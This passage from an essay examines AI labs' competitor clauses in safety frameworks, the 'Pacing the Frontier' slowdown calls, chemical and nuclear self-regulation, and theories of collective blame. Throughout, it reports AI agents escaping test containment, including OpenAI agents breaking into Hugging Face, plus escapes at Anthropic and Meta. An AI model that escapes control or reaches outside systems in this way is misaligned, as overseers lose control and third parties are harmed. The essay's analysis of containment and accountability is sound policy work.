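The labs have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which OpenAI has since begun to rewrite, let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

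Anthropic's competitor clauses are the most detailed. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from a stricter list of measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. An appendix adds commitments for three situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
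- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case themselves. It will delay until it can "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors".
- A competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic makes no commitment for a close race in which one serious competitor is careless, which is probably the most likely case. It writes only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in circumstances its commitments don't cover. Its commitment about competitors with strong safety measures resembles A's promise in the game, but applies only if every relevant competitor is strict. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

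The commitments to delay also apply only to models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress. Models may soon meet the second condition. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

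Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, pausing if necessary. The company then revised the policy and weakened that commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones.

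Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The American political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models on its own. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

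In the policy, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

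Anthropic's case for a weaker promise seems to rest mainly on competition. Uncertain tests don't require a weaker promise, since Anthropic had responded to uncertainty about biological weapons by applying the stricter safeguards anyway. A company that can't build a required safeguard can still keep the old promise by declining to train the model, but Anthropic was unwilling to do that if its rivals went ahead. It was also acting in advance, since the policy acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", and the announcement says Anthropic had been able to adopt its third level of safeguards alone at reasonable cost.

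In exchange, Anthropic now has to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a set of safety goals against which it grades itself. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI judged it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow. But it also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything comparable.

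### Calls to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading labs and a few other AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development across all the leading companies. The signatories say that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz) includes the full text, with 1,224 signatures. The number had passed 1,300 by 4 August, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), a statement by an American congressman.

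The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz reproduces a rough count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. He noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording. The statement therefore came partly from the companies themselves, as well as from worried staff.

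The statement doesn't ask any lab to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but were concerned about how the technology was advancing (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In the game's terms, they were asking for the verification that would make "strict if you are strict" believable. The request is sensible, but the companies gave up nothing by signing the statement, and a lab that intended to keep racing could endorse it too.

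Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research markedly since the summer, and that the Hugging Face incident could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He wanted every lab to behave as if the incident had happened to it.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. This would need government support because competition law restricts such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step straight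 away, without waiting for its rivals. That step is the easiest of the three, and it would let labs trust each other's promises.

Altman agreed within hours and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Elon Musk, whose company sells Anthropic data-centre capacity, wrote that "Dario is right". Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, but sees the proposal as a way to protect the leading companies from competition. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya similarly accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf accepted that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, but questioned whether the industry should police itself, especially under the company that was winning the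 race. These suspicions are reasonable, since a slowdown that froze everyone's position would benefit the leader most, but they don't show that the danger is invented.

On 30 November, Amodei announced steps Anthropic was taking alone. It had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart".

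The 14 days are much shorter than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends as a legal rule for every lab. The Straits Times attributed the gap to pressure from investors in Anthropic, which had gone public earlier that month. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. The two-lab game predicts roughly this gap, because a lab will accept a much stricter rule if it binds its rivals too.

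### Whether competition excuses a single lab

A lab that has weakened a standard can argue that holding firm would have achieved nothing, because another company would have built the same model slightly later and perhaps with less care. If this replaceability argument is sound, every lab can use it to excuse weakening its own standards.

Estimates of what Anthropic's restraint will achieve give some support to the argument that rivals make restraint useless. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) calculates that the six-week delay will put off dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up while AI research accelerated, delaying the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar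 work by about four. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These are medians from very uncertain models. But the six-week delay achieves so little partly because Anthropic didn't stop its other research in the meantime, so the estimate is better evidence that the restraint was limited than that rivals make restraint useless.

The argument also works for only some harms. It may apply to the general advance of AI, where several companies are close to the same abilities, but it doesn't apply to a particular accident. If OpenAI had contained its agents in July 2026, no rival would have broken into Hugging Face in its place. Competition can't excuse a lab for harm that its own carelessness caused and that nobody else was about to cause.

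Even where rivals could replace a lab, its choices affect theirs. Anthropic claims some credit for the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published after its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls the result a "race to the top" and thinks it works best when a lab at the front of the field leads it, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore draws other labs into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards a safety standard he considers woefully inadequate.

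A leading lab can't easily claim both that its good example moves the industry and that its restraint would change nothing. Anthropic's best answer is that rivals copy easy practices more readily than burdensome ones. This fits the record so far fairly well, since other labs copied the idea of a safety framework and OpenAI promised to match the outside evaluators, but nobody stuck to a burdensome promise to pause. But if other labs follow a leader when it tightens its standards, they may also follow when it loosens them, as GovAI feared. Google DeepMind and OpenAI published their competitor clauses in 2025, so Anthropic can't have started the practice by rewriting its policy in 2026, but as the most safety-conscious lab, it made the practice respectable.

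Lobbying against regulation further weakens the excuse. Only a binding rule can reliably penalize weak testing enough to make strict testing each lab's best choice, so a lab that fights such rules helps create the competitive pressure it complains about. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required large developers to adopt safety plans and undergo outside audits, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. A company can oppose a bill in good faith because it is badly designed or because another level of government should act, but it should then give some support to a workable alternative. If it opposes every proposal that comes close to passing, it has little basis for blaming its rivals for the lack of rules.

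Anthropic has a better record here, although it gave SB 1047 only guarded support, after asking for amendments that weakened it. In June 2026, Amodei published a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, which Anthropic intended to back with substantial funds. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argued in November that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. This record makes the competition excuse more credible for Anthropic than for a lab that has resisted regulation, at least when only a common rule could spread the burden of a precaution. It doesn't excuse skipping a precaution whose burden the company could bear alone.

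### Self-regulation in chemicals and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries have tried to solve this problem without leaving it to government. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies feared that the public would turn against all of them. In 1989 their trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to commit to codes on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbours. In the programme's first decade, the association neither required outside checks nor expelled companies for breaking the codes.

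King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with non-members. They used data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, weighting each facility's reported emissions by toxicity and comparing it with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members tended to be dirtier than their peers before the programme began, and they improved more slowly than non-members once it was running. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies with poor records could benefit from the programme's reputation without making the improvements it called for.

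Later research is more mixed. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, by the same two economists in the same year, estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. An explosion is costly for the company that causes it and embarrassing for the whole industry, while extra pollution is easier to overlook. If this explains the difference, AI labs would co-operate best on preventing visible disasters and worst on dangers that outsiders can't see, such as poor monitoring inside the company.

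The American nuclear industry did better. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company operating a nuclear plant joined. INPO sends teams, including staff from other utilities, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and shows the results to a meeting of the companies' chief executives, so those whose plants do poorly have to face their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the grades when it sets premiums. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. The drop can't all be credited to INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, tightened its own rules over the same period.

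INPO also depended on the regulator's power. For years it criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without much effect. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) tells the story. The utilities were hostages of each other because a serious accident at one plant could have led the public and the government to close them all.

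AI labs share some of that vulnerability, but they lack two things that helped INPO. No regulator has comparable power to shut down a careless American lab, and the labs compete far more directly. In the 1980s most utilities were local monopolies, so a utility that spent an extra month on safety didn't lose customers to a rival.

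## Whether a group of rival companies can be to blame

The leading labs have no common body as strong as the nuclear industry's INPO, so it is less clear whom people mean when they blame "the labs" for a weak standard. They might mean that several companies each did wrong, which philosophers call shared responsibility. Or they might mean that the group itself did wrong, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* explains is collective responsibility in the strict sense. The distinction matters because a group's blame could be greater than the sum of its members' blame.

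### Companies and forums as collective agents

In 1987 a car ferry, the Herald of Free Enterprise, sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that its operator had very bad safety standards, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List (2019) takes the case from his fellow philosopher Philip Pettit and argues in *Group Responsibility* that some organisations can be to blame in their own right, over and above the people in them.

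List asks whether a group meets the conditions that make a person fit to be blamed. The group must be able to judge its own choices as right or wrong and act on those judgments, have reasonable access to the relevant information, and control what it does. He doesn't infer that a group is to blame from a shortage of individual culprits, because some harms, such as a freak stampede in a town centre, are nobody's fault.

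Peter French, an influential defender of corporate responsibility, explained how a company can act as a single agent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, a company has an "internal decision structure", made up of a chart of its posts and rules that distinguish the company's decisions from merely personal ones. If OpenAI's executives approve a release through the company's official procedure, OpenAI has released the model. If an employee smuggles the model out on a memory stick, OpenAI hasn't released it, though it may be to blame for poor security. A group with its own procedure for making decisions is a collective agent.

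Each leading lab clearly qualifies, because its safety framework is a procedure for judging whether the company's choices are acceptable. List's condition about information also rules out ignorance as an excuse for OpenAI in the Hugging Face break-in. The people leading OpenAI's response didn't know how the agents had been communicating, but some of their colleagues did, so the company had reasonable access to the knowledge it needed.

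The leading labs together are not a collective agent, because they have no shared procedure for making decisions and nobody can commit them all. Even the White House accord didn't make its six signatories a collective agent, despite Huang's remark that they were moving together as one. List distinguishes collective agents from people who merely act together, such as two people carrying furniture downstairs. The signatories made their promises together, but each is still a separate agent that can keep or break its own promises.

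The Frontier Model Forum comes closer to being a group that can be blamed, since it admits members, publishes reports and gives out research grants. Critics can reasonably blame it for a bad report or for ignoring a danger it should have covered. But French also looked for standards of conduct that a group enforces on its members, and the Forum cannot fine a member that ignores its advice. The Forum also doesn't control what its members release, so it isn't to blame for those releases.

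The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be more fully a collective agent if it could test models and refuse to certify them. List suggests that the law could require powerful organisations to show, before they receive a charter or licence, that they have the procedures that make them fit to take responsibility. A government could require the same of the new body before relying on its certificates.

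Such a body could also adopt a standard that none of its members believes in. Suppose three labs must decide whether a method of isolating models during tests is good enough to become the common standard. They agree that the method has to block escapes, detect misbehaviour and let staff shut a test down quickly.

| | Blocks escapes? | Detects misbehaviour? | Allows quick shutdown? | Good enough? |
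|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lab A** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Lab B** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Lab C** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every lab thinks the method is inadequate. But if the body votes on each requirement separately, all three pass by two votes to one, so it concludes that the method is adequate and adopts it. List describes the same pattern in a court of three judges deciding whether someone broke a contract. He adds that, more generally, a group that wants consistent views on connected questions can't always follow its majority on every one.

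If a model then escaped, each lab could truthfully say that it had never thought the method good enough. The body would still be to blame, because it adopted the method through its own procedure. The labs would also bear some blame, because they designed the voting procedure and could see where it was leading. Any lab that used the method despite considering it inadequate would be to blame for that decision too.

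### Rivals who fail to organise

Many of the labs' shared failures are omissions, such as the lack of a common rule for containing models during tests. The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a "random collection" of strangers can be to blame for an omission. In one of her examples, three pedestrians find a man trapped in a collapsed building with a bleeding leg. They can't decide what to do first or how to organise themselves, so they do nothing. Held blames them for failing to become a group that could decide. She limited the argument to cases where the right action is "obvious to the reasonable person" and the expected result is "clearly favorable", as quoted in Doan's *Collective Inaction and Collective Epistemic Agency*.

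The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds Held's verdict puzzling, because all the blame falls on the three individuals and none on the group. One sensible person could have taken charge and tied a tourniquet, whereas one lab can propose a common standard but can't create it alone. *The limits of joint duties* (Schwenkenbecher 2014) explains that unstructured groups are not collective agents, but notes that several authors think their members may still be able to act together. The ability to act together is enough for Held's kind of blame.

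The labs are also far better organised than three strangers in a street. Larry May, another philosopher, describes a "putative group" that has no decision procedure but has enough leadership and solidarity to create one. The labs are rivals, so their solidarity is limited, but they have had a forum since 2023, and its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a group that could have prevented harm is to blame only if people also had grounds to expect it to act. All the leading labs except xAI gave people those grounds in July 2023, when they promised at the White House to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards.

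Test containment meets Held's conditions fairly well. By 21 July 2026, when OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, every leading lab had reason to worry about its own tests. A common minimum standard for isolating tests and deciding when to stop them would have been an obvious and fairly easy response. The White House accord followed ten weeks later, which was quick for an industry agreement, but it still lets each company write its own minimum standards. Critics can blame the labs for having no common rule after July. They have a weaker case for the months before, because it is less clear how much each lab knew then about escapes at the others.

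Schmid (2017), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, also holds that unorganised people can be responsible together for failing to act. Schmid's crucial condition is that they have the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. On this view, what the labs knew matters more than how often they met.

Slowing down AI development is a harder case, since reasonable people disagree about whether to do it and how. Doan objects that Held's conditions excuse people whenever a problem has no ready-made solution. He imagines that the characters of the television comedy Seinfeld know their way of life is damaging the climate, but a policeman can't blame them because nobody can tell him exactly what they should do instead.

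Held's partial answer was that people who think a political system obviously needs changing, but aren't sure how, may consider themselves responsible for their group's failure to become one that can make decisions. This fits the labs well, because the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all supported slowing down, and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies have asked for the means to do so. Each lab can be to blame for the group's failure to create a way to decide on a pace, even if nobody yet knows what the right pace is. Competition law partly excuses the labs, because it restricts agreements between rivals, but it doesn't stop them from asking governments for permission.

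### Shared faults and joint projects

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher, considered a wider range of cases in an essay first published in 1968, including close-knit groups such as clans, where every member may have to answer for the wrongdoing of one. In *Collective Responsibility* (Arendt, 1987), Hannah Arendt agreed with him that people can be responsible in this way for things they haven't done, but not guilty of them. The labs are much less close-knit than a clan, so at most one could ask them all to help repair the damage after an accident at one of them, perhaps through a common fund, without accusing the others of causing it.

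Feinberg's example of drunk drivers fits the labs better. Many people drive home drunk, and one of them hits somebody. Only that driver is guilty of the injury, but the others were just as much at fault for driving drunk and were lucky not to hit anyone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all had models that escaped from tests and reached outside systems. If Anthropic's and Meta's escapes did less damage mainly by luck, those companies deserve similar blame for weak containment. Only OpenAI is responsible for what happened to Hugging Face, and it was not just unlucky, because its staff had seen warning signs for weeks.

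Sometimes every member contributes to the harm, though not equally. The leaders of a looting mob are more to blame than people who hung back, and the company that drafted a weak pledge may be more to blame than one that only signed it. The next section discusses how to measure each member's share of the blame.

In Feinberg's last kind of case, the fault lies in the group's structure. For example, a philosophy department promises to supervise a student's dissertation, but the two lecturers who had agreed to do it leave, and none of the others is willing to read it. The department has broken its promise because it had no arrangement for keeping it, even though none of the remaining lecturers had personally promised anything. An industry forum would have a similar fault if it promised to develop safety standards but assigned nobody to look for new dangers.

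The Berkeley philosopher Christopher Kutz gives a reason to blame everyone who takes part in a joint wrong, including those who made no difference to the result. About 1,000 aircraft with 8,000 crew took part in the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. Levine points out in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that one aircraft fewer would not have changed the number of deaths. Each airman could therefore truthfully say that he had made no difference. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2010), Kutz nevertheless holds every airman accountable for the firebombing, because each intentionally took part in it. He bases this accountability on a "participatory intention", an intention to do one's part in something that a group does together.

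If Kutz is right, a lab that helps to write a weak standard can't escape blame by saying that its rivals would have adopted the same one without it. But his account requires a joint project, and the race between the labs isn't one, because each lab is trying to beat the others rather than carry out a shared plan as the bomber crews did. A racing lab may be to blame for its own carelessness without being an accomplice in its rivals' carelessness. It could become an accomplice by working with them, for example by agreeing in a forum to leave an awkward danger out of a standard. The law of conspiracy, which a later section covers, makes a similar distinction.

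A lab might reply that it joined the accord to make AI safer and never intended to take part in anything wrong. Kutz discusses a comparable defence from Miriam, a university researcher who leans towards pacifism. The American Defense Department pays for her laboratory research on technology that will probably end up in weapons, but she insists that she only works in the lab. Kutz thinks she can't sustain this view psychologically, because her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

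Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, objects that some people can keep up almost any flattering view of themselves. She would ask instead whether a person's account of their role is coherent, given the rules and aims of the organisation they serve. Her test is easier to apply to companies, because it relies more on documents than on states of mind. If a lab said it had signed the accord to submit to outside scrutiny, it would have to explain why it had accepted an audit of whether its controls operate "as intended", which apparently means as the lab itself intended.

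### The individualist objection and the dissenting lab

Some philosophers reject collective blame altogether. H. D. Lewis, who considered in 1948 whether the German people were guilty of Nazi crimes, called collective blame "barbarous" because he thought people could be guilty only of conduct they themselves believed to be wrong. R. S. Downie argued that groups don't make moral choices and therefore can't have moral faults. Manuel Velasquez applied this kind of view to companies. He held that when a company does harm, the blame belongs to the individuals who made its policy, carried it out or supervised it.

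Defenders reply that some facts about a group aren't facts about its members. French observed that a person can't disband or pass an amendment, and David Cooper pointed out that a group can survive a complete change of membership. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's promise even if everybody who wrote it has left.

This reply doesn't show that a group has the control over its actions that blame requires. List and Pettit argue that control is no more mysterious in a group than in a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this insufficient because it doesn't explain how a group can exercise control beyond that of its members. More recent philosophers argue that an organisation has enough control if it can recognise reasons and act on them. A lab that changes its testing rules after an accident seems to do this.

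Much of this dispute hardly affects judgments about the labs. Someone who thinks only people can be to blame can still ask which executives approved a weak standard. Someone who accepts that OpenAI can be to blame has little reason to exempt a standards body with its own board and rules.

The complaint about fairness is more serious. Suppose four labs adopt a weak rule and a fifth objects. Held argued that an organised group's responsibility doesn't automatically pass to each member, so if the labs adopted the rule through an organised body, critics can blame that body without blaming the fifth lab. If the labs have only an informal understanding, there is no separate body to blame, and Held thought that every member of such a group would be to blame. Dissent therefore matters most in a loose group like the one the labs form now.

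Most philosophers who accept collective responsibility agree that people who openly resist their group's wrongdoing escape the blame for it. Under what Howard McGary calls the "dissociation condition," members are exempt if they dissociate themselves from the group's bad actions or policies by opposing them. Juha Räikkä is stricter. He holds that opposing a bad practice clears a person only if they can do so without supporting another, and he doubts that many people in a polluting society can.

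Anthropic is in a similar position. It pays for its safety research and its campaign for regulation by selling advanced models, which speeds up the race it wants to slow. But a lab could hardly meet Räikkä's condition without closing down, and if dissent earns a lab no credit, it has less reason to dissent. McGary's condition is more useful, and it can still be fairly strict for labs because they choose their associations. Jan Narveson argues that members bear less responsibility for a group they didn't choose to enter or can't leave. A lab can't use that excuse, because it can decline to join a forum or sign an accord, and it can withdraw later.

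To meet McGary's condition, a lab would need to explain what was wrong with a proposed standard before the others adopted it. It should do so publicly, since a private objection leaves everyone else relying on a standard the lab knows is weak. It should take stricter precautions wherever it can do so alone, and it couldn't defend itself after an accident by citing the weak standard. If its rivals kept using its membership to make the standard look respectable, it would have to leave the group.

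No leading lab appears to have gone this far. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the White House accord, but not signing counts as opposition only if a company explains why. Anthropic has come closest, by offering outside evaluators access without waiting for its rivals, delaying a training run and campaigning for binding rules. But it also dropped its promise to pause, and it signed the accord 17 days after Amodei argued that the labs must slow down. A company can reasonably sign a weak agreement as a first step if it says clearly that the agreement is weak.

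The same condition applies inside a company. If the reports are accurate, the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring dissociated themselves from the practice. They could have done more by resigning or going public sooner, but they are much less to blame than the executives who carried on.

### Whether safety frameworks shift blame to the model

After an AI accident, people often say that a model "went rogue". In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) argues that safety frameworks, and the laws based on them, encourage this habit and so shift blame from the developers to the model. These frameworks and laws define many dangers as things that a model does, such as escaping control or undermining its safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, covers a model's ability to copy itself, whether on instruction or on its own initiative, and its definition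 leaves out the person who gave the instruction.

Singhal objects that a model's judgment comes from the people who produced its training data, ranked its answers and wrote the principles it learned to follow. Other people chose the thresholds at which the developer must add safeguards. He borrows a comparison from the French sociologist Bruno Latour: a speed bump slows drivers as its engineer intended, even when the engineer isn't there. When a model does something its makers didn't foresee, he argues, calling it rogue presents "a gap in human judgment as an act of the machine". The "conscience fallacy" of the title is the belief that a whole system is safe because its developer has given the model a conscience.

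Singhal compares this with the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. He thinks that with AI models, the blame falls on the machine instead, and this protects the people behind it.

Frameworks probably shift blame less than Singhal suggests. Listing dangerous things a model might do doesn't imply that the model is at fault, just as a carmaker that tests for brake failure isn't blaming the brakes. Singhal accepts that frameworks and laws also give developers duties. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described its own mistakes as well as its agents' behaviour, and Senator Blumenthal wrote to the company's chief executive.

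Tracing a model's judgment back to everyone who shaped it could also spread the blame too thinly, because so many people wrote the text it learned from. Singhal's answer is to hold people and institutions responsible according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. By that measure, the labs are far more responsible than the writers, most of whom never knew a lab was using their work.

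AI models might one day be fit to take some blame themselves. List sees no reason in principle why sophisticated robots couldn't meet the conditions he applies to people and companies. But a model's guilt wouldn't clear the company that trained and released it, just as a company's guilt doesn't clear the executives who made its decisions.

Singhal's most practical proposal is that incident reports should cover who made the decisions, as well as what the model did. For the Hugging Face incident, that would mean recording who chose to let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, and what instructions they were following. Labs could keep similar records when they write standards together. If the minutes showed who proposed each threshold and who objected, outsiders could distinguish companies that dissented from those that kept quiet.

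## How to divide responsibility among the companies

Minutes might show that five companies voted for a weak standard, but not how much blame each one bears. An equal split gives each company a fifth, which seems too little for a company that could have blocked the standard alone, and perhaps too much for one whose vote could never have changed the outcome.

### How close each vote came to deciding the result

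On the simplest test of causation, a vote caused a result if the result would have been different without it. By that test nobody causes a unanimous decision, because the standard would still pass if any one company changed its vote. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this odd conclusion by asking how many other votes would have to change before this one became decisive. If the smallest such number is k, then

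degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

A company's degree of responsibility is 1 if its vote was decisive given how the others voted, and 0 if no change in the other votes could have made it decisive. A company that voted against the standard also gets 0.

Suppose five labs decide by simple majority how to isolate models during tests, and they adopt a method that is too weak. If the vote is 5–0, two other labs would have to switch sides before any one lab's vote decided the outcome, so k is 2 and each lab's degree of responsibility is 1/3. If the vote is 4–1, only one other lab that voted yes would have to switch, so k is 1 and each of the four yes-voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it is 3–2, each of the three yes-voters could have blocked the method by switching its own vote, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

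These numbers need not sum to one: they sum to 5/3 after the 5–0 vote and to 3 after the 3–2 vote. Halpern warns in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that although the degree lies between 0 and 1, it doesn't behave like a probability. This suits blame, since a lab that could have stopped a bad decision is no less at fault because two others could have stopped it too. Dividing a bill for damages, however, requires shares that add up to the whole, such as the market shares that some courts have used.

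The formula awkwardly gives each voter less responsibility as a unanimous group grows. In Chockler and Halpern's own example, an election won 11–0, each voter's degree of responsibility is only 1/6. Five labs could therefore each halve their responsibility, from 1/3 to 1/6, by inviting six compliant newcomers to vote with them. Labs that did this to reduce their responsibility would surely deserve more blame.

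The same reasoning applies when a lab argues that a rival would have done the harm anyway. In another of the paper's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0 and Suzy's is 1/2, because her throw would have been decisive only if Billy had held back. (Suzy's rises to 1 if we allow that Billy's throw, though perfectly accurate, might have missed.) A lab that releases a dangerous model shortly before its rival is in Suzy's position, so the rival's readiness reduces the lab's responsibility but doesn't remove it.

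The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known, but blame also depends on what the company knew when it acted. A person's degree of blame is their average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. In Chockler and Halpern's example, only one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as the others to have the live bullets, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

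Suppose Lab A votes for a proposed standard that it knows is weak, and thinks the standard is equally likely to pass 3–2 or 5–0. Its responsibility would be 1 in the first case and 1/3 in the second, so its degree of blame is the average, 2/3. If it honestly believed the standard was adequate, its blame for a later accident could be close to zero. But Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may ask what someone should have known, as with a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking for its documented side effects. A lab that approved an isolation method without testing it couldn't use its ignorance as an excuse either.

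Chockler and Halpern include knowledge in their measure but deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives. They note that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima, but that judging him morally requires asking what else he could have done. A lab that voted for a weak standard because the only alternative was no standard deserves less blame than one that voted for it to avoid a better one, even if the formula gives both the same number.

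### Voting power

Members of a standards body might have unequal votes, and a company's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, two American game theorists, proposed a better one. Imagine that the members join a coalition in favour of a proposal one at a time. The member whose votes first bring the coalition up to the number required is pivotal. A member's power is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal:

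voting power = orders in which the member is pivotal / all possible orders

Suppose a body has three large labs with 3 votes each and two small firms with 1 vote each, and a proposal needs 6 of the 11 votes to pass. A small firm's vote can decide the outcome only when the members already in favor have exactly 5 votes. No combination of the other members' votes (3, 3, 3 and 1) adds up to 5, so the small firms together hold 18% of the votes but have no voting power.

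If a proposal needs only 5 votes, a small firm is pivotal when the members that joined before it have exactly 4 votes, which requires one large lab and the other small firm. This happens in 12 of the 120 orders, so each small firm has 10% of the power and each large lab has about 27%. If the vote must be unanimous, the last member to join is always pivotal. Each of the five is last in a fifth of the orders, so each has 20% of the power. The table also gives each member's degree of responsibility if all five vote for a weak standard.

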